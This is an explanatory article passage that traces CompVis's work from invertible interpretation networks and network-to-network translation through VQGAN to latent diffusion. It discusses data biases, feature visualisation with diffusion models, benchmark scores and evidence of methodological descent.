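Rombach and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from their edits of celebrity faces. Changing the beard factor had no effect on women's faces, but changing gender also changed hair length. They write that this suggests the model has learned "the correct causal structure", in which gender causes beards rather than the reverse.

Models that generate faces in different ways can fit the same training data equally well. Suppose that 100 photographs show 20 men with beards, 30 men without and 50 women without. A model that sets gender first would make half the faces male and give 40 per cent of the men beards. A model that sets beards first would give 20 per cent of all faces beards, make all of those male, and make 37.5 per cent of the others male. Both models produce the same mix of faces, so a loss based on the probability of the data is the same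 for both.

A simpler explanation for the edits is the lack of bearded women in the photographs. In the first paper's experiment without pairs, adding a beard usually changed the gender as well, so the outcome may depend on the training method.

### One face in two data sets

The condition in a conditional INN doesn't have to come from a network. In *A Note on Data Biases in Generative Models*, Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) replaced z with a label for the picture's data set. They trained one autoencoder on several face data sets together, so that v would contain whatever doesn't depend on the data set. To see how a face from FFHQ, a varied collection, would look in CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs, they computed v with the FFHQ label and ran F backwards with the CelebA-HQ label.

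The CelebA-HQ versions had more make-up and fewer wrinkles, and varied less in age, hair and skin. In the note, Esser and colleagues also question how people judge progress in image generation. The last three faces in a well-known series that appeared to show several years of improvement in the models came from three different data sets. They reproduced part of this apparent improvement with a single model by changing only the label.

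They caution that the combined data set has biases of its own and that the autoencoder may reconstruct a face inaccurately. Training by maximum likelihood can also make faces more average, which viewers may find more attractive. They stress that data sets aren't the only cause of social bias in machine learning. The loss also doesn't guarantee that the same v stands for the same person under both labels. In the pictures, F appears to preserve at least the viewpoint and much of the appearance, but this comes from how the network happens to learn.

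Generators can also shift the biases in their data. Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained generators without text or labels and used a classifier to compare how often attributes appeared in real and generated pictures (*Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, 2025). For a large diffusion model trained on CelebA, the average difference was 0.71 percentage points for fairly clear-cut attributes such as glasses, and 3.25 points for graded ones such as smiling or looking young. BigGAN, a different type of generator, shifted attribute frequencies more, despite similar image quality.

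Some of the larger shift comes from the classifier, because many faces lie close to its boundary between "young" and "not young", and a small change can move them across it. Zhang and colleagues didn't test conditional INNs, but their results are a reason not to attribute every difference between two rendered faces to the photographs alone.

### Sampling with diffusion models

Later researchers still sampled many images from one representation, but mostly replaced the INN with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise in small steps. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, trained such a model with z as an extra input. Their model needs no separate autoencoder, but it doesn't provide a v that a user can extract from one picture and combine with the z of another.

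They also checked whether each generated picture matched the representation z it was made from, which FID doesn't measure. They put each picture back through the network and ranked 50,000 real images by how close their representations were to the picture's. For Dino, a network trained without labels, the image that had supplied z came first almost every time, with an average rank of 1.00. For a network trained with labels, the average rank was 5.65.

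Networks like Dino learn by giving similar outputs for altered copies of an image. The samples showed that the representations people normally use still contained the object's size, the background colours and whether the picture was in greyscale, although many researchers had assumed from the training method that these representations ignored such alterations. Much of this information disappeared only in an extra part of the network that users discard after training. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) later used the same sampling method to show what its own model captures.

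In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) added a trainable branch to a small, pretrained version of Stable Diffusion. The branch reads a classifier's last feature map before the classifier averages it over the image, which removes information about where things are. They generated 10,000 pictures per classifier and checked whether the classifier gave each one the same top answer as the original image. It did for 81 per cent of pictures with SwinV2, a recent classifier, and for 63 per cent with ResNet-50. When the branch read the averaged features instead, the figures fell to 23 and 22 per cent.

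Even the better samples matched the original features only approximately. The median cosine similarity, which is 1 for feature vectors pointing in the same direction, was 0.57 for SwinV2 and 0.40 for ResNet-50. Some of the variation among these samples may therefore come from the generator's errors rather than from what the classifier ignores. Neukirch and colleagues also have to train a new branch for every classifier and layer.

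A powerful generator can also make a representation seem to contain more information than it does. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) treats reconstruction quality as a direct measure of how much information the features preserve. This approach failed in a case described in *Do You Remember?* (2026), where a diffusion decoder produced blurred faces with recognisable outlines and skin tones from a language model's hidden states. A controlled experiment showed that the outlines and skin tones came from what the decoder had learned about faces in general, not from the hidden states.

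Good reconstructions can still be genuine. According to *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026), researchers had considered it impractical to decode the features of DINOv2, a successor to Dino, because training encourages the model to ignore differences in properties such as colour. Work from 2025 showed that a decoder can accurately reconstruct images like those it was trained on. It may distort the colours of other images.

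## Translating between networks and the path to latent diffusion

CompVis built its invertible networks to explain other networks, but from the first paper on, the group also used them to generate images. Its later work developed image generation much further than explanation.

### Generating pictures with the interpretation network

An autoencoder alone is a poor generator. Its codes occupy an irregular part of the space of possible codes, and a random code from elsewhere usually decodes to nothing recognisable. The interpretation network T can fix this if it learns from single images instead of pairs. Running it backwards on random numbers u from the bell curve then gives plausible codes for the decoder G:

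x = G(T⁻¹(u))

This is a two-stage model: the autoencoder learns to compress pictures, and then T learns what the compressed codes look like. Esser and colleagues tested it on digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and faces (CelebA), with these FID scores:

| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with T | 6.4 | 16.0 | 45.7 | 20.2 |
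| TwoStageVAE | 12.6 | 29.3 | 72.9 | 44.4 |
| WGAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN-GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.3 |

TwoStageVAE, by Bin Dai and David Wipf, uses a second variational autoencoder in place of T. The two WGANs are generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a discriminator network is trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones, and a generator network is trained to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as real.

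The scores for the other methods come from Dai and Wipf's paper. Esser and colleagues attribute their improvement mainly to the autoencoder, which trains stably and can use a learned measure of image similarity. A better autoencoder would help any second stage, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from T.

### From sentences to pictures

The conditional INN F removes from an image code c the information that a representation z already contains, leaving a residual v. Its training does not require z and c to come from the same kind of data. If z represents a sentence and c is the input of an image generator, running F backwards translates the sentence into a picture. The residual v supplies what the sentence does not specify, such as the background or the viewpoint.

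Rombach and colleagues used this to join the language model BERT to the image generator BigGAN. Neither can turn text into pictures on its own, and both stayed frozen. BigGAN takes 140 random numbers and one of 1,000 classes as input. It converts the class into 128 more numbers, so c has 268 numbers in total.

They trained F on automatically produced pairs of sentences and BigGAN inputs. For each pair, they drew a random input, generated a picture from it and ran a captioning network on the picture. A version of BERT that gives similar sentences similar representations then turned the caption into z.

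Each class corresponds to one fixed list of 128 numbers, and a probability density model can raise its score without limit by concentrating probability on such isolated points. To prevent this, a small variational autoencoder first adds noise to the numbers, which spreads each point into a cloud.

Rombach and colleagues tested the result on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with descriptions. Besides FID they reported the Inception Score, which is higher when the Inception classifier recognises each picture confidently and the pictures cover many classes:

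| Method | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| BERT to BigGAN | 34.7 | 30.63 |
| SD-GAN | 35.7 | not reported |
| DM-GAN | 30.5 | 32.64 |
| AttnGAN | 25.9 | 35.49 |

This was competitive with systems built specially for the task, but neither score measures whether a picture matches its sentence. The Inception Score may also favour BigGAN, because BigGAN and the Inception classifier both learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Rombach and colleagues point out that they didn't train on COCO's images, but the captioning network did, so F learned from captions in COCO's style. F is also limited to pictures BigGAN can already generate, so it can only find the input whose picture best fits the sentence.

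Training F requires no gradients from either frozen network, so it is possible even with a network that users can run but not modify. Rombach and colleagues released code that does this with BigBiGAN, a related generator available only in a different programming framework. Their code also includes a version that translates sentences into the codes of an autoencoder trained on COCO.

### One autoencoder for several tasks

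In another set of experiments, Rombach and colleagues kept the second network the same and changed the first. They trained one autoencoder on 211,306 pictures of animals and combined it with several networks that can't generate anything themselves.

When z was the final label map of a segmentation model, F produced varied animals that fitted the map. When z was the set of scores the model computes just before choosing the labels, the samples varied much less, because those scores still contain information such as the animal's colour. To turn edge drawings into photographs, the researchers chose a classifier trained on pictures with altered textures, which responds to shape. To fill in masked pictures, they chose an ordinary classifier, which responds to texture and so preserved the fur that was still visible.

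Diagnosis and generation both depend on a layer's invariances. F has to fill in at random whatever the layer discards, so a user who knows these invariances can predict which parts of the picture the layer will control.

This scheme can also separate shape from appearance, a problem the group had worked on earlier. Rombach and colleagues used the code of a picture as c and the code of a warped copy as z. The copy keeps the picture's appearance but not its shape, so v has to supply the shape. After training, they took v from one animal and z from another, and the decoded picture had the first animal's shape and the second's appearance. The method needed no shape detector or labels, but, as in the group's 2019 work, they had to choose the distortions.

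The gain in these tasks comes from modelling the ambiguity as well as from reusing good networks, as the averaged pictures from an ordinary network showed.

### The cost of translation

Rombach and colleagues presented the method as a way for institutions without large budgets to use expensive models. They estimated the cost of one training run for each network:

| Network | Hardware and time | Energy | Electricity cost |
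|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional INN | 1 Titan X, up to 1 day | 14.4 kWh | €3.11 |
| BERT | 8 V100s, 10.3 days | 865.2 kWh | €186.88 |
| BigGAN | 8 V100s, 15 days | 1,260 kWh | €272.16 |

Training BigGAN took about 88 times as much energy as training the conditional INN. This is a rough estimate, calculated by multiplying training time by the hardware's power rating, and it leaves out failed runs and the price of the machines. The saving depends on others having already trained and released suitable networks, and it shrinks if the user must first train an autoencoder.

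### VQGAN

In *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (December 2020), the same three researchers, Esser, Rombach and Ommer, replaced the invertible second stage with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer compares every element of a sequence with every other. If each pixel is an element, a 256 by 256 picture has 65,536 elements and about 4.3 billion pairs, which is far too many. The researchers therefore compressed the picture first, typically to a 16 by 16 grid, which has 256 elements and 65,536 pairs.

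They called their autoencoder VQGAN. Its encoder computes a list of numbers for each position in the grid and replaces it with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, usually of 1,024 entries. The picture becomes a sequence s of codebook indices, much like a sentence made of words. The transformer learns to predict each index from those before it, which gives the probability of the whole sequence:

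p(s) = p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · p(s₃ | s₁, s₂) · …

To generate an image, the transformer samples the indices one at a time, and the decoder turns the finished grid into pixels. A condition such as a class label or a segmentation map goes in front of the sequence, so the transformer processes it before predicting the first index.

Such strong compression usually makes pictures blurry. VQGAN counters this with a perceptual loss, which compares images by the features of a trained classifier instead of pixel by pixel, and with a discriminator that judges small patches. The discriminator's loss has to be neither too weak to matter nor so strong that it overrides the reconstruction. Training sets its weight λ automatically:

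λ = |∇ reconstruction loss| / (|∇ discriminator loss| + δ)

Both gradients are taken with respect to the last layer of the decoder, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the reconstruction gradient has length 2 and the discriminator's has length 0.5, λ is about 4, which gives the two losses roughly equal influence on that layer.

Esser and colleagues also tested the effect of compression by keeping the transformer's window at 16 by 16 elements and varying how much of the picture each element covered. With elements of 8 by 8 pixels, the window covered only part of a face, and some generated faces had half a beard. With elements of 16 by 16 pixels, the faces were consistent. The choice of second stage also mattered. On FFHQ faces, a convolutional network on VQGAN codes reached an FID of 21.9, while the transformer reached 9.6.

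In the same paper, Esser and colleagues warn that a generator can improve its FID by copying training data. When they deliberately trained a large model on FFHQ for too long, it reproduced faces from the training data, and its FID improved to 2.68.

### Latent diffusion

A year later, the group replaced the transformer with a diffusion model. Diffusion models already produced excellent pictures, but they worked directly on pixels and had to process the full picture at each of many steps. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) moved diffusion into the latent space of an autoencoder.

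During training, the encoder turns a picture into a code c, and the procedure mixes it with random noise ε:

cₜ = αₜ · c + σₜ · ε

The step number t determines the proportions, from almost pure code to almost pure noise. A network ε̂ receives the noisy code, the step and a condition y, and tries to predict the noise:

loss = |ε − ε̂(cₜ, t, y)|²

Generation starts from pure noise, and the decoder runs only once, after the last step.

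A text prompt conditions the network through cross-attention. The network computes a query for each position in the image code, and a key and a value for each word of the prompt. How well a position's query matches a word's key determines how much of that word's value the position receives. A position where the network is forming a hat can draw mostly on the word "hat".

Unlike the transformer, the diffusion model uses a convolutional network suited to grids, so it can handle larger codes and the autoencoder doesn't have to compress as much. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers. Shrinking each side by a factor of 4 leaves 12,288, and a factor of 8 leaves 4,096. Rombach and colleagues trained models with factors from 1 (no compression) to 32 on the same hardware for the same number of steps. The model with a factor of 8 had an FID 38 points lower than the one working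 on pixels. A factor of 32 discarded too much detail, which the diffusion model can't restore.

On ImageNet classes, the latent diffusion model without guidance (a technique that strengthens the condition) reached an FID of 10.56 after 271 days of computing on one V100, by the paper's conversion. ADM, a leading diffusion model on pixels, reached 10.94 after 916 days. On COCO captions, the guided text-to-image model reached an FID of 12.63 and an Inception Score of 30.29, below the 34.7 of BERT to BigGAN. The test procedures may differ, but this gap is another reason not to read much into the earlier Inception Score.

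### The three designs compared

| | Network-to-network translation | VQGAN with transformer | Latent diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image code | 128 numbers (268 for BigGAN) | Grid of codebook indices, usually 16 by 16 | Larger grid, such as 64 by 64 with 3 numbers each |
| Second stage | Conditional INN | Transformer | Diffusion model |
| Condition | Representation from a frozen network, or a label | Label or map, placed before the code | Text or labels through cross-attention, or maps joined to the code |
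| Main purpose | Reusing and diagnosing existing networks | High-resolution pictures | High-resolution pictures at lower cost |

All three separate compression from generation and reuse the compressing part. Esser and colleagues note that one VQGAN can serve different tasks, and the latent diffusion paper describes having to train the autoencoder only once as a "notable advantage".

In latent diffusion, however, the second stage takes most of the training compute. In the translation paper, the frozen networks had taken the most compute to train, and the second stage took less than a day. In latent diffusion, the autoencoder with a downsampling factor of 4 took 29 V100-days to train, and the ImageNet diffusion model took 271. Reusing the autoencoder saves compute, but the user still has to train a large generator for each new kind of condition or find a released one.

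### Evidence of descent

The strongest evidence for direct inheritance is the adaptive weight λ. The VQGAN paper's formula for λ also appears in the appendix of the translation paper, where it balances the same two kinds of loss in the animal autoencoder. The VQGAN paper doesn't cite this earlier appearance.

That animal autoencoder had a perceptual loss, a patch discriminator and a penalty that kept its codes close to a normal distribution. Latent diffusion's autoencoder follows VQGAN, and one of its two versions has the same three components, though the penalty is very small. The main change is that it encodes an image as a grid, which preserves where things are in the picture, instead of as a single list of 128 numbers.

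The group's VQGAN paper lists all three interpretability papers among the closest earlier work, but as two-stage generators with a normalizing flow as the second stage. The latent diffusion paper lists the translation paper among two-stage methods and singles it out for its general transfer between the codes of different domains. It also cites the note on data biases in its discussion of social impact, but cites neither the interpretation network nor *Making Sense of CNNs*. It credits Dai and Wipf, VQGAN and other codebook models for the decision to train in two phases.

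The released code for the translation paper uses the setting "first_stage_config" for the network that produces the images and "cond_stage_config" for the network that supplies the condition. Both later papers also call the autoencoder the first stage. The shared term is weak evidence by itself, since dividing models into stages was common in the field.

These papers also overlap in authors and funding. Esser, Rombach and Ommer co-wrote all of them, and Dominik Lorenz, who led the 2019 work on separating shape from appearance, joined them for the latent diffusion paper. That paper, which describes the method behind Stable Diffusion, acknowledges support from KI Absicherung, a project meant to make pedestrian detection safer.

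### Other ancestors

Much of the design came from other groups. VQ-VAE, by Aäron van den Oord and colleagues, introduced the learned codebook and a second model that predicts its entries one by one. VQ-VAE-2 extended it to larger images. Dai and Wipf had argued, with theory and experiments, for learning the distribution of an autoencoder's codes in a separate stage. Generative Latent Flow put a normalizing flow on top of an autoencoder in 2019, and Esser and colleagues did the same with T in 2020.

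Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced diffusion models in 2015, and Jonathan Ho and colleagues made them competitive in 2020. VQGAN's encoder and decoder follow the network design in Ho's paper, so diffusion research influenced CompVis before the group began working on diffusion models.

Earlier in 2021, a method called LSGM had already run diffusion on an autoencoder's codes, training the autoencoder and the diffusion model together. Rombach and colleagues trained them one after the other, which avoids having to balance good reconstruction against codes that are easy to model. On CelebA-HQ faces, they reached an FID of 5.11, against 7.22 for LSGM.

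### What the generators left behind

The first property lost was exact invertibility, in the move to the transformer. The transformer makes a separate random choice for every index, so it has no v that a user can take from one picture and combine with another condition. It still gives an exact probability for the whole sequence. The diffusion model no longer provides this, since its loss is a reweighted version of a bound on the probability.

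In the latent diffusion paper, Rombach and colleagues write that normalizing flows generate large images efficiently but with lower quality than GANs. The reported scores support this for flows that work on pixels. On CelebA-HQ, Glow had an FID of 69.0, compared with 10.2 for VQGAN with a transformer. The scores don't show whether a larger flow working on good latent codes could have matched the other models. However, coupling layers restrict how a flow network can be built, and the other designs don't have this restriction.

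Latent diffusion also dropped named factors. Users control the picture through a prompt or a map, and training does not assign colour and shape to separate parts of the code. The frozen expert was no longer central either. Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder together with the diffusion model, whereas the translation paper had left BERT unchanged.

The most important change is that neither later paper aims to show what another network has learned. Their experiments measure image quality, speed and compute, and a generator can do well on all three even if its own representations are as hard to interpret as those of the classifiers the group first studied. Other researchers have since made the generator a diagnostic tool again. FeatInv, for example, uses a small version of Stable Diffusion this way.
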